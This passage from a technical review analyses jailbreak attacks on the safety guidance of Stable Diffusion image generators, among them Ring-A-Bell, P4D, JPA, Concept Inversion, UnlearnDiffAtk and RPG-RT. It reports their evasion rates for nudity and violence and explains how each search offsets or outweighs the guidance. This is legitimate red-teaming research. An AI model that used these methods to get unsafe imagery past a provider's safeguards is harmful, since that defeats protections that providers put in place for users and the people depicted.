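| Violence, original prompts | 60.4% | 28% | 34% | 20.8% | 16% |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 96.4% | 80% | 76.4% | 50% | 19.2% |

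Two of the 95 original nudity prompts got past SLD at Max, compared with 40 of the searched prompts. Medium, the default setting, gave almost no protection against the searched prompts. At this sample size, a rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about five points, so the large increases are real, but the gap between the negative prompt and Max on nudity may be due to chance.

The violence results are less uniform. At SLD's Max setting the attack gained eight prompts out of 250, while under the negative prompt the rate nearly tripled. SLD's fallback to the unconditional prediction might explain the difference, and so might its momentum at Max. Breadth of wording doesn't obviously explain it, since the negative prompt was a list of eight broad terms, several of which also appear in SLD's safety concept. Q16's false alarms also make the low numbers at Max hard to interpret.

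### Three attempts instead of one

Hsu and colleagues also report a "union" result. They ran the attack on each original prompt with three settings and counted a success if any of the three new prompts produced a flagged image. The rates are bound to be higher than with one setting, since each original prompt gets three chances.

The fair comparison would be three images from each original prompt, which they did not run. The one-image rates do put a ceiling on it. If a prompt set succeeds at rate $p$ and the images are independent, at most $1 - (1-p)^3$ of the prompts will succeed at least once in three tries. (The true figure is lower if some prompts are much likelier to succeed than others.)

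| At least one success in three | No protection | Negative prompt | SLD Medium | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, original prompts (ceiling) | 89% | 12% | 66% | 33% | 6% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell union | 97.89% | 49.47% | 100% | 86.32% | 57.89% |
| Violence, original prompts (ceiling) | 94% | 63% | 71% | 50% | 41% |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell union | 99.6% | 94.8% | 97.2% | 80.4% | 40.4% |

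On every guided model, the attack's rate for nudity is far higher than three tries with the untouched prompts could have produced. For violence at Max, the rate doubles from 19.2 to 40.4 per cent, but three tries with the untouched prompts could have produced that increase too, so it is weak evidence that the attack works there.

Jain and colleagues report violence rates for Ring-A-Bell that match the union row, although they describe a different negative prompt. The two papers probably report the same measurement, so their agreement should not count as confirmation.

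### Evasive prompts or more explicit ones?

The prompts that evaded guidance also raised the nudity rate of the unprotected model, from 52.63 to 93.68 per cent. That model had no guidance to evade, so the search works partly by making prompts request the concept more strongly. The prompts' wording supports this, since Hsu and colleagues found that three of the four online services they tried blocked nearly all of the raw prompts for containing sensitive words.

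A more explicit prompt can produce the concept in more images or produce more of it in each image. The first effect explains little of the result. Before the attack, the rate at Max was 4 per cent of the unprotected rate. If Max had kept removing the same share of images, it would have let through about 4 per cent of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but it let through 42 per cent. The same ratio rose from 8 to 37 per cent for the negative prompt and from 58 to 98 per cent for Medium.

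The second is the outweighing route, and the objective seems suited to it, since it adds a multiple of the concept to a prompt that often contained some already. The decline from 92 per cent at Medium to 61 at Strong and 42 at Max also fits, because a stronger push should defeat more of the prompts. This isn't conclusive, because the settings differ in warm-up and threshold as well as in strength. Measurements by Jain and colleagues also suggest that many Ring-A-Bell prompts succeed against a negative prompt by matching the concept closely, without exceeding it.

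Hsu and colleagues compared their prompts only with the originals and with other attacks. A useful control would have been the same I2P prompts with a few plain words for the concept added by hand. If these did nearly as well, the search would explain little of the attack's success.

### What the choice of pairs changes

For nudity, the largest set of pairs gave the highest rate on every guided model. At SLD Max, the rate was 42 per cent with the largest set and 24 per cent with the smallest. With the negative prompt, the difference was small, 35 per cent against 33. Hsu and colleagues conclude that more examples separate the vector from the context of particular sentences.

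For violence, the variety of the pairs mattered as well as their number. The smaller sets contained only scenes with blood, and the largest added firearms and robbery. The rate against the negative prompt rose from 81 to 89 per cent as the number of blood scenes grew, then fell to 80 when firearms and robbery were added. Hsu and colleagues attribute the fall to Q16, which detects blood very readily. The larger set may have produced a vector that represented violence better even though the score fell, which is a drawback for a benchmark.

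Adding more of the vector didn't steadily raise the rates either. As $\eta$ grew, the rates for nudity moved up and down by a few points, while those for violence rose and then levelled off. When $\eta$ is very large, probably no real string of words can match the target.

The search method mattered more than these settings in some cases. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with a gradient-based search for the same target, the nudity rate under the negative prompt rose from 35 to 57 per cent, while the violence rate fell from 80 to 32. A low evasion rate may therefore only mean that the search was poor, and a provider should treat such rates as a lower bound on what is possible with a text encoder alone.

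### QF-Attack, a baseline built for something else

The baseline in these experiments was QF-Attack. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduced it to test how much adding five characters to a prompt could change the picture. The search picks characters that make the new prompt's embedding as dissimilar as possible from the original's. On an unprotected model, this lowered a standard score of text-image agreement from 0.277 to 0.203, while five random characters lowered it only to 0.271.

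A targeted version removes one object and leaves the rest alone. Zhuang and colleagues compared the embeddings of sentences with and without the object, marked the elements whose difference had the same sign in nearly every pair, and let the search change only those elements. In one example, a bicycle disappears but the brick wall behind it stays. The list of marked elements is an early form of the concept vector, but it omits the size and direction of the differences.

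Hsu and colleagues tried to use the method to produce nudity and violence by having it remove clothing, or words for peace, from the I2P prompts. This had little effect on the guided models. The nudity rate rose from 2 to 9 per cent at SLD Max, changed by about two points or less in the other three guided settings, and fell by one point in the unprotected model. The violence rate changed by no more than four points in any guided setting. These small effects are about what one would expect, because the method was designed to delete things using five characters, so Ring-A-Bell's large lead over it is only weak evidence of Ring-A-Bell's strength.

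### Antonyms and random characters

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* (JPA), built their concept vector from pairs of single words with opposite meanings, as one might pair "snowy" with "dry". They added this vector to the original prompt's embedding to get a target, as Ring-A-Bell does. They kept the original prompt and optimised a short prefix for it, using gradients through the text encoder, until the embedding of the prefix and prompt together pointed in nearly the same direction as the target. They barred a list of sensitive words from the prefix.

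They tested 142 I2P nudity prompts and re-ran the other attacks, using the union version of Ring-A-Bell.

| Nudity, evasion rate | Negative prompt | SLD Medium | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.09% | 26.76% | 13.38% | 3.79% |
| QF-Attack | 4.21% | 22.15% | 11.59% | 9.47% |
| Random characters | 33.33% | 75.35% | 54.23% | 48.59% |
| Ring-A-Bell (union) | 56.97% | 87.65% | 69.05% | 57.57% |
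| JPA | 64.79% | 90.85% | 71.83% | 62.04% |

The row for random characters is the most surprising. Text chosen without a concept vector raised the rate at Max from 4 to 49 per cent, and JPA added only another 13 points. Ma and colleagues do not explain this, but they report that the random baseline took 29 minutes per prompt, against under 7 for JPA, which suggests that the baseline tried many candidates. If so, its rate is largely due to repeated tries. The vector appears to help mainly against the negative prompt, where JPA reached nearly twice the random rate.

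The figures need some caution because some may be based on a different set of prompts. Hsu and colleagues report a rate of 9.47 per cent for QF-Attack at Max, which is impossible with 142 prompts and one verdict on each, since 13 successes give 9.15 per cent and 14 give 9.86. Nine successes out of 95 prompts would give 9.47.

On violence, SLD at Max looks much weaker in the tests by Ma and colleagues, who used 90 prompts with violence levels above 90 per cent, than in those by Hsu and colleagues, who had found evasion rates of 40 per cent at most. JPA evaded it on 94 per cent of Ma and colleagues' prompts, Ring-A-Bell on 91 per cent and random characters on 83 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without an attack. The most likely reason for the difference is the starting prompts, because a search needs to add less violence to a prompt that is already violent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge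 that their attack is weaker when it starts from entirely harmless prompts.

They also tested whether an attacker needs the right text encoder. JPA's rate fell from 67 per cent to 41 with BERT and 49 with T5, two language models trained on text alone. JPA also reached 67 per cent on ESD, where random characters reached 38. If the encoder test used ESD too, the search with BERT may have gained almost nothing from its vector.

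### Re-tests and newer attacks

Later measurements of Ring-A-Bell on guided models are mostly higher than the original ones, including the nudity figures that Choi and colleagues obtained for SLD at Max. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used 100 I2P prompts in each of four categories, with a multimodal language model as judge, and reported an average success rate of 75 per cent at Max and 88 per cent at Strong. The judges, categories and prompt sets differ between studies, so the results don't give a single success rate, but they make the 19 per cent for violence look like an exception.

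Differences in set-up can produce a spread this large even when the code is correct. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eleven attacks in *PixJail*, including Ring-A-Bell and JPA. When they copied each paper's own settings, their results differed from the published ones by 2.1 per cent on average. Under one shared protocol, Ring-A-Bell's success rate on open Stable Diffusion models was between 50 and 67 per cent, compared with the 94 to 96 per cent that Hsu and colleagues measured without protection.

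Researchers still use the attack as a test. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes a version adapted to recent image models, which succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts against unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Ring-A-Bell's prompts are easy to recognise, however. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Ring-A-Bell's prompts averaged 4,736, compared with 505 for ordinary I2P prompts. A gibberish detector flagged all of the Ring-A-Bell prompts but also 51 per cent of the I2P prompts, so using it as a filter would block many ordinary prompts. On five weight-edited models, none of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts succeeded when the image also had to match the original request and look reasonably good. Evasion rates count any unsafe image, even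 one that has little to do with the attacker's request.

Komaei Koma and colleagues use the concept vector differently in their own attack, BEAP. They rank the words of an ordinary dictionary by how closely their embeddings align with the vector, and give the top few to a language model as hints. The language model writes readable prompts and revises them based on the resulting images' scores, with a limit of 100 images per starting prompt.

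Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested a harmless object, using a model from which a method called Receler had removed golf balls. The model drew none for 50 prompts that named them. Ring-A-Bell brought golf balls back for 8 per cent of the prompts and BEAP for 92 per cent. Without the vector's hints, BEAP still reached 86 per cent. For nudity, BEAP's average success rate over the five weight-edited models was 97.8 per cent with the hints and 94.6 per cent without, so feedback from the model's own images accounted for most of BEAP's success. They did not test SLD or a negative prompt, and it remains unclear how much a concept vector would add to such a search on a guided model.

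## What happens when prompts are optimised against the guided sampler itself?

Ring-A-Bell's search cannot check whether a prompt would offset the guidance, but someone with a copy of the protected model can, at least in principle. They can run the denoising network on a candidate prompt, measure how far its prediction is from the one they need, and use the gradient to change the prompt to reduce the gap. *TRCE* (2025), a paper on weight editing, calls such attacks model-aware and attacks like Ring-A-Bell model-agnostic.

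Researchers have tried three model-aware methods on guided models. They differ mainly in what the search compares the protected model's prediction with.

| Method | What the search minimises | What the attacker needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting4Debugging (P4D) | Gap between the protected model's prediction and an unprotected model's | Both models and a prompt that works on the unprotected one | Text |
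| Concept Inversion | Gap between the guided prediction for a new vector and the unguided prediction for the concept | The model, the safety concept and example pictures | A vector |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Gap between the protected model's prediction and the noise added to a target picture | The protected model and one target picture | Text |

### Matching an unprotected model

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, present P4D as a tool for developers who want to test a safeguard before release. Suppose a provider suppresses umbrellas. P4D starts with a prompt $P$ that makes an unprotected model draw an umbrella. It encodes that picture as a latent and adds the amount of noise that belongs to a randomly chosen step, which gives $z_t$. The unprotected model then predicts the noise in $z_t$ from the original prompt, and the protected model predicts it from a candidate prompt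 $P^*$. The search changes $P^*$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\epsilon(z_t, P) - \epsilon'(z_t, P^*)\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the protected model's prediction after any guidance. If the two predictions agreed at every step, the protected sampler would draw the same umbrella. This is the offset condition from the earlier derivation, turned into a quantity that a computer can minimise.

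The candidate prompt has to consist of real tokens, so a gradient cannot change it in small steps. P4D therefore keeps a continuous vector for each token position. At every update, it finds the token embedding nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those embeddings, and applies it to the continuous vectors. The text changes when a vector has moved closer to a different token. The P4D-N variant optimises a fixed-length prompt from scratch, while P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts new tokens at regular intervals, which makes the result easier to read.

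The printed formula compares the unprotected model's prediction without classifier-free guidance to the protected model's prediction after guidance. It is unclear whether the code does the same, but if it does, the search optimises towards too weak a target. In the earlier two-element example, a prompt with a concept component of about 1.13 would satisfy the formula under simplified SLD, but reproducing the unprotected sampler's full output takes 2.0. With 1.13, the picture would follow the concept only as strongly as the unprotected sampler does at a guidance scale of 1.

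### What the search achieved

To count only prompts that the safeguard had handled, Chin and colleagues generated three images for each of the 854 nudity prompts in I2P. They kept a prompt if the unprotected model produced at least one unsafe image and the protected model produced none. This left 204 prompts for SLD at Max, 112 for Strong and 209 for the negative prompt. They then ran the attack, generated three images from each new prompt and counted the prompt as a success if NudeNet flagged any of its images. The union row counts an original prompt if either variant of P4D succeeded on it.

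| Nudity, evasion rate | Negative prompt | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens inserted in the prompt | 18.24% | 23.12% | 22.94% |
| Words of the prompt shuffled | 11.44% | 21.96% | 27.74% |
| P4D-N | 25.44% | 34.03% | 25.67% |
| P4D-K | 20.36% | 37.84% | 38.69% |
| P4D, union of both | 40.98% | 55.29% | 52.66% |

About half of the prompts that SLD had handled could be changed so that it no longer handled them, but that figure alone overstates what the optimisation contributed. Shuffling the words of the original prompt, which takes no model and no computation, beat P4D-N at Max. The optimised union also gets six images per original prompt, while each simple baseline gets three. If the successes of shuffling and random insertion were independent, their union would reach about 28 per cent under the negative prompt, 40 at Strong and 44 at Max. The optimised union is 8 to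 15 points higher, a real gain but much smaller than the bottom row suggests.

Access to the protected model added even less for P4D-N. Chin and colleagues also tried PEZ, an existing method that searches for text whose CLIP embedding matches a given picture, without using the protected model. PEZ reached 21 per cent under the negative prompt, 29 at Strong and 25 at Max, and P4D-N was one to six points ahead of it. On the 1,667 prompts from all seven I2P categories at Max, the two P4D variants reached 22 and 26 per cent separately and 41 per cent together, while shuffling reached 22.

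Strong protected less well than Max, despite their similar union rates. Both sets come from the same prompts and the same unprotected model, so Strong's smaller set means that it had already failed on at least 92 prompts that Max handled. Chin and colleagues also ran only 25 denoising steps, so Strong's seven-step warm-up took up more than a quarter of the run, about twice its share in a run of 50. The negative prompt is harder still to compare, because they tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SLD on version 1.4. Its lower rate may be due as much to the filtering of version 2.0's training data as to the guidance.

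### Turning the guidance off during the search

Chin and colleagues then repeated the search without the safety concept or the guidance step, and restored both to test the optimised prompt. One would expect this to weaken the attack, since the search no longer has any information about the protection it has to get past.

| Nudity, evasion rate | Guidance on during search | Guidance off during search |
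|---|---|---|
| P4D-N, SLD Max | 25.67% | 40.98% |
| P4D-N, SLD Strong | 34.03% | 50.25% |
| P4D-N, negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% |
| P4D-K, SLD Max | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| P4D-K, SLD Strong | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| P4D-K, negative prompt | 20.36% | 32.46% |

All six rates rose. Three rose by 12 to 16 points, more than chance would easily produce with one or two hundred prompts, and the other three rose by five points or less. P4D-K gained almost nothing at Max, where P4D-N gained 15 points.

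Chin and colleagues call this "information obfuscation". They argue that the guidance restricts which prompts the search can explore, so the search misses prompts that would have worked and the model looks safer than it is. They compare it with "obfuscated gradients", a problem that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 for image classifiers. Some defences against adversarial images made the classifier's gradient useless to an attacker, so gradient-based attacks failed and the defences appeared robust until someone attacked them without relying on that gradient. A typical warning sign is that an attack works better when it is optimised without the defence than with it.

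The parallel is loose. SLD's threshold switches the push on or off abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect that jump, so at Strong the guidance could mislead a gradient-based search in this way. At Max the threshold spares almost no element, so there are few jumps, yet P4D-N still gained 15 points. P4D-K gained 12 points with a negative prompt, which has no threshold. Broken gradients alone cannot explain these results, which leaves the broader claim that the guidance narrows the search.

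A search that ignores the guidance can still find prompts that beat it, and the experiment doesn't show why. SLD does not change the weights, so with its guidance off, the protected and unprotected models are the same network. The loss then reaches zero when the new prompt produces the same predictions as the original. But such a prompt would also produce the same guided picture from the same starting noise, and the guidance had already handled that picture. The successful prompts must therefore only approximate the original's predictions. A short string written from scratch may keep the main subject of the picture and lose the rest, which would strengthen the concept relative to everything else and favour the outweighing route. Or the search may produce varied prompts, each with some chance of success, as shuffling does.

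In either case, a provider who tests a guided model only with prompts optimised through the guidance will underestimate the evasion rate. For SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the search with the guidance off needs only the public weights, so the attacker doesn't have to know the provider's safety concept or settings. P4D therefore needs nearly the same access as Ring-A-Bell, although it takes far more computation.

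Chin and colleagues used the less computationally demanding search, with the guidance off, for their later experiments. When they varied the length of the string in P4D-N, no single length worked best in every case. If a prompt counted as a success when any of three lengths worked, the success rate was 66 per cent at Max, 78 per cent at Strong and 60 per cent under the negative prompt. These rates are based on nine images for each original prompt.

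### Learning a vector that offsets the guidance

Concept Inversion, the method by which Pham and colleagues learned new "words", gives up the requirement that the result be text. It builds on textual inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new object from a few pictures. Textual inversion adds a placeholder to the vocabulary and learns a vector $v$ for it that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon(z_t, c_*)\|^2,$$

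where $c_*$ is the placeholder with the vector $v$ behind it, $z_t$ comes from one of the example pictures, and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the attacker added. This is the network's own training error, except that only the vector changes and the weights stay fixed.

Pham and colleagues found that this ordinary version worked against the weight-edited models but not against a negative prompt or SLD. The earlier derivation explains why. Let $e_*$ be the prediction for the learned vector. If the training goes well, the vector describes the example pictures about as well as the concept's name does, so $e_*$ ends up close to the safety concept's prediction $e_S$. A negative prompt then causes the collapse that Jain and colleagues described, and simplified SLD gives roughly the unconditional prediction. The attack fails even when the training succeeds because the training loss does not include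 guidance. It works on a weight-edited model because the ordinary sampler multiplies whatever the vector adds by the guidance scale.

Chin and colleagues also had some success with ordinary textual inversion. It evaded the negative prompt for 8 per cent of prompts, SLD at Max for 14 per cent, and SLD at Strong for 36 per cent, slightly more than P4D-N with the guidance on. Strong applies no push during its warm-up or above its small threshold, so a vector that only matches the concept can still work.

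Pham and colleagues solved the problem by including the guidance in the objective. For a negative prompt, the new vector minimises the expected value of

$$\big\|\,[e_0 + s(e_S - e_0)] - [e_S + s(e_* - e_S)]\,\big\|^2.$$

The first bracket is the output of ordinary classifier-free guidance when the prompt names the concept, and the second is the output for the learned vector with the negative prompt. The published formula does not mark which term contains the learned vector, but the paper's pseudocode for SLD does. The expression is zero when $e_*$ meets the earlier offset condition for a prompt that names the concept. In the worked example, this means a concept component of 1.87.

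SLD needed more work because its push at each step depends on earlier pushes through the momentum term. An exact calculation would have to keep every earlier step in memory, so Pham and colleagues computed the push at a sample of evenly spaced steps. They found that using more memory gave a better approximation and a stronger attack.

The offset is finite only because SLD limits its guidance. *SP-Guard* (2025) criticises this limit because capping the guidance factor at 1 prevents the guidance from growing to meet a highly unsafe prompt, even at the Max setting. If the guidance could grow without limit, the new objective would have no fixed target.

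### What the learned vectors recovered

Pham and colleagues learned a vector for each object from 30 example pictures and generated 500 images per object. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object, first when the prompt named it and then when the prompt used the learned vector.

| Object | No protection | Negative prompt, named | Negative prompt, vector | SLD Medium, named | SLD Medium, vector |
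|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 79.6% | 25.4% | 78.4% | 20.6% | 72.0% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 4.0% | 82.8% | 0.8% | 86.6% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 60.2% | 98.8% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 32.8% | 77.2% | 52.8% | 95.8% |
| Average of ten objects | 77.9% | 28.6% | 76.2% | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The results were similar for the likenesses of two film actors. Under SLD at Medium, a face classifier recognised them in 5 per cent of images before the attack and 72 per cent after it. With a negative prompt, the rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent. The unprotected model's rate was 91 per cent.

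For chain saws, the vector did better than the plain word does on the unprotected model, so the method can strengthen a concept as well as restore it. It also appeared to strengthen nudity. Averaged over the seven protections Pham and colleagues tested, putting a learned vector in front of the I2P prompts raised the count of exposed body parts from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the unprotected model. The training settings may have contributed to this strengthening at SLD's Medium level. The appendix lists the Max parameters for training vectors against SLD, while the object table reports Medium. If those vectors were trained against Max, they were optimised to offset stronger guidance than Medium applies.

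The finding that SLD was the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent hardly fits its Medium setting, where the recovered accuracy for objects was the highest of all seven. Pham and colleagues write that they could counteract Weak, Medium and, in most cases, Strong. For objects and likenesses they give rates only at Medium, so they give no evasion rate to support their claim that Max was the most difficult.

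### A vector is not a prompt

A Concept Inversion attack produces a list of numbers that the attacker has to insert into the model's vocabulary, which nobody can do through a text box. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025), which uses Concept Inversion as a baseline, describes it as injecting a learned placeholder token into the model's text embedding. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but cannot modify them, knows which protection is in use, and has a fairly powerful computer. This is a sensible test for a weight-edited model, but an attacker with that much access to a guided model could delete the guidance step. The results on guided models therefore do not measure the risk to a hosted service.

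*SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on a different defence, reports the same gap. An attacker who directly altered the embedding of the end-of-text token could get past that defence, but could not convert the altered embedding back into a valid prompt.

Restricting an attacker to real tokens seems to lower the success rate only slightly, at least for searches of the quality Chin and colleagues used. They tested a version of P4D that optimises continuous vectors and never converts them to tokens. Against SLD Max, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time when it started from scratch and 34 per cent when it kept the original prompt, compared with 26 and 39 per cent for the text versions. Every string of tokens is also a set of vectors, so the best vectors must do at least as well as the best text. The vector version scored lower only because its search failed to find them.

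A provider, by contrast, can use vectors. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes using Concept Inversion to obtain an embedding of a harmful concept from example pictures. In principle, such an embedding could replace the hand-written text of a safety concept.

### Working from the protected model alone

P4D runs two networks, one protected and one unprotected. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does without the unprotected one. Its method, UnlearnDiffAtk, relies on a diffusion model's ability to classify pictures. To decide whether a picture shows an umbrella or a church, one adds noise to it, has the network predict that noise under each label, and chooses the label that gives the smaller error. By Bayes' rule, this is the more probable label if both were equally likely beforehand.

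The attacker chooses a target picture $x$ that contains the unwanted content and looks for the prompt $c'$ that the protected model would most readily assign to it as a label. Strictly, this means comparing $c'$ with every other possible label. Zhang and colleagues bound that comparison from above by a sum of two parts, only one of which depends on $c'$. The other can be dropped, which leaves

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c')\|^2,$$

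where $\theta^*$ stands for the protected model and $x_t$ is the noised target. The search changes only a few tokens in front of the original prompt. The target picture can come from anywhere, including the internet, so the attacker needs no unprotected model at all.

Apart from the restriction to tokens, this is the same error that ordinary textual inversion minimises. By the argument above, minimising it should work badly against guidance unless the protected model's prediction already includes the guidance. The formula doesn't show whether the prediction does, because it identifies the protected model by its weights, and SLD has the same weights as the original model. If Zhang and colleagues left the guidance out, their search was close to P4D's with the guidance off.

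They tested SLD only at Max, and re-ran P4D on the same prompts.

| Evasion rate at SLD Max | Nudity (142 prompts) | Violence (756 prompts) | Illegal activity (727 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 77.46% | 62.43% | 81.98% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 82.39% | 62.57% | 82.81% |

The gap is seven prompts for nudity and one for violence. UnlearnDiffAtk has a clearer advantage in computing time, taking 26 minutes per prompt on one GPU compared with 35 for P4D.

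P4D's rate is far above those Chin and colleagues reported, probably mainly because Zhang and colleagues include prompts that worked before any attack, which Chin and colleagues had removed. The effect can be estimated from Chin and colleagues' prompt counts. Their set for the weight-edited model ESD had 361 prompts, so the unprotected model must have drawn nudity for at least that many, and SLD at Max had suppressed it for only 204 of them. P4D's union failed on about 97 of the 204. Counting all the remaining prompts as successes would raise its rate at Max from 53 to at least 73 per cent, close to the 77 per cent in the table. The high rates for UnlearnDiffAtk therefore measure the share of prompts that get through with or without the attack's help, and are weak evidence of how much the optimisation adds. Zhang and colleagues ran a random-text control only on ESD, where it reached 58 per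 cent against 76 for the full attack.

### Learning from the guided model's pictures

Two of the newer white-box attacks, *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* and *TINA* (2026), target weight-edited models. *TINA* is an inversion attack that uses no text. The most detailed recent results on guided models come from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025), whose attack has no access to the model's internals. It optimises a language model that rewrites prompts, rather than individual prompts.

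RPG-RT works in rounds. A language model without safety training writes 30 variations of each starting prompt, and the attacker submits them all to the protected system. The system may refuse, return a harmless picture or return an unsafe one. Unsafe pictures rank highest. Among pictures of the same kind, a separate scoring model gives higher scores to those with more of the unwanted content and those closer to what the original prompt would have shown. The attacker then uses direct preference optimisation to fine-tune the language model on pairs of better and worse rewrites, and starts the next round. With 95 starting prompts, each round takes 2,850 requests, so this attacker is much more exposed to rate limits and monitoring than one who searches offline.

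Cao and colleagues tested each attack with 30 images per prompt, generated from random starting noise. Their percentages fit a count over all 2,850 images, so they give the share of images that were unsafe. They should therefore be lower than rates that count a prompt if any of its images is unsafe.

| Nudity, share of images flagged | Negative prompt | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D-N | 11.16% | 31.37% | 23.93% |
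| P4D-K | 15.19% | 29.93% | 18.07% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 22.04% | 72.46% | 44.88% |
| RPG-RT | 82.98% | 76.95% | 41.15% |

Ring-A-Bell beat both versions of P4D on all three protections, and at Max it also beat RPG-RT. White-box access to the guided sampler gave no advantage here. P4D's prompts may work best with the starting noise they were tuned on, which would make them less successful in a test with new noise. Ring-A-Bell's search involves no latent, so its prompts are not tuned to any particular noise.

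RPG-RT stands out against the negative prompt, where its rate is nearly four times Ring-A-Bell's. Its pictures there were also much closer to those of the unprotected model, with an FID of 58 against 101 for Ring-A-Bell. Cao and colleagues do not examine why. The rewriter sees which wordings get through, so it may have learned to avoid the terms in the negative prompt, which would be the going-round route. It could also have reached the same rate by learning to ask for more of the concept. Measuring how close its prompts' predictions are to the safety concept's, as Jain and colleagues did for Ring-A-Bell, would help to decide between these explanations.

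The trained rewriter also works on prompts it has not seen. On 94 new nudity prompts against SLD at Strong, it reached 69.5 per cent without further training, about the same as Ring-A-Bell (69.2 per cent), which had to search again for each prompt. Cao and colleagues also tested other subjects, replacing SLD's safety concept with keywords for each. At Strong, RPG-RT produced flagged images 62 per cent of the time for violence and 51 per cent for trademarks, compared with 28 and 16 per cent for the best other attack. For politicians it reached 11 per cent, about the same as the best of the others. Ring-A-Bell's rate for violence in this test was under 4 per cent, whereas Hsu and colleagues had measured 50 per cent at the same setting. The two tests used different prompts, safety concepts and ways of counting, but the gap is so wide that neither number can safely be treated as the attack's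 true strength against SLD.

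## What do image inputs and several prompts at once add?

The attacks described so far use a single text prompt, and their main difficulty is finding words that produce the noise prediction the attacker needs. Many image generators also accept a picture to imitate or edit, or several weighted prompts. The safety concept is still only text, but these inputs give the user other ways to change the noise prediction, and some are easier to adjust precisely than words.

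### Several prompts in one sum

A sampler can follow several prompts at once by adding up their guidance terms. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, write the combined prediction as

$$\hat\epsilon = e_0 + \sum_j d_j\, s_j\,(e_j - e_0).$$

Here $e_j$ is the prediction for prompt $j$ and $s_j$ is its guidance scale. The sign $d_j$ is $+1$ to move towards the prompt and $-1$ to move away from it. Simplified SLD has two terms in this sum, a positive one for the user's prompt and a negative one for the safety concept. If the interface lets users add terms, those terms go into the same sum as the provider's.

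In the earlier two-element example, simplified SLD gave a value of 0 for a prompt with a concept component of 1.0. A second prompt that names the concept, at the same scale of 7.5, would add 7.5 and restore the unguided value. A single prompt needed a concept component of 2.0 to do this, but with weighted prompts the user can set the multiplier directly.

Whether this works on a hosted service depends on how the provider combines the prompts' predictions. If the sampler subtracts the negative prompt's prediction, instead of the unconditional one, from each prompt's prediction, the second prompt contributes $s(e_2 - e_S)$. This term is zero when the second prompt matches the concept exactly, whatever its weight. A provider could also cap the weights.

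Petsiuk and Saenko did not test SLD. They argue that SLD and their attack both rely on adding terms to the sum, so an attacker who can add terms could disable or negate SLD and get the unprotected model back. This is true if the attacker runs the sampling code, but unproven if a provider applies guidance on its own machines. They note that Midjourney and Stability AI offer interfaces for several prompts, but they tested neither.

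### The zebra and the cake

Petsiuk and Saenko tested weight-edited models, which pose a different problem for the attacker. Editing the weights to remove zebras changes the model's prediction for "zebra" itself, so adding another term for "zebra" may not help much. They assume that the edit is strongest at the removed concept and weaker for concepts further from it, so they use a distant concept, such as cake, to recover the zebra. They start with a prompt for a zebra standing in a field, add a term for a zebra-shaped cake, and subtract a term for a cake. The cake parts roughly cancel, and much of the zebra remains.

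Let the first element of each prediction stand for zebras and the second for cakes. Suppose the edited model predicts $(0.1, 0)$ for the zebra prompt, $(0.7, 1)$ for the zebra-shaped cake and $(0, 1)$ for the plain cake. Adding the first two predictions and subtracting the third gives $(0.8, 0)$. A guided model's weights are unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need the cake prompts there.

The theory behind the attack is simplified. Petsiuk and Saenko describe the edited model's guidance for a concept $c$ as a mixture,

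$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + (1 - \lambda(c))\,g^*(c),$$

where $g^*(c)$ is the original model's guidance, $y_0$ is the replacement that the edit aims for, and $\lambda(c)$ decays exponentially with distance from the removed concept. If the zebra-shaped cake is far enough away, $\lambda$ is close to zero for both cake terms and their difference approaches the original guidance for a zebra. But guidance has thousands of elements, and a single number $\lambda$ can rarely describe how an edit changed all of them. The zebra-shaped cake also has to be far from "zebra" while still containing a full zebra's worth of guidance, and these two requirements conflict.

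The attack worked on every editing method tested. The tests on objects and on cartoon or film characters covered ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which computes the new weights directly, and Ablating Concepts, which retrains the model to draw a related concept instead. All three drew the removed concept much more often under attack. The attacks worked less well on Ablating Concepts after 200 training steps than after the suggested 100. The nudity tests used 95 I2P prompts on ESD, UCE and Selective Amnesia, and in some cases the attacked model produced more nudity than the original model.

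They chose the cake by hand and used no optimisation. However, they did not compare the attack with raising the guidance scale, which would also amplify whatever remained of the concept after the edit, so some of the gain may come from the extra strength rather than the detour.

### What an input picture changes

One of the two main ways a picture can enter the sampler is through an image-prompt adapter, which encodes it and feeds the result to the cross-attention layers alongside the words. If the sampler uses the picture only in the prompt's prediction, guidance multiplies the picture's contribution along with the prompt's. In the earlier example, a prompt with a concept component of 1.0 and a picture that adds another 1.0 would completely offset simplified SLD.

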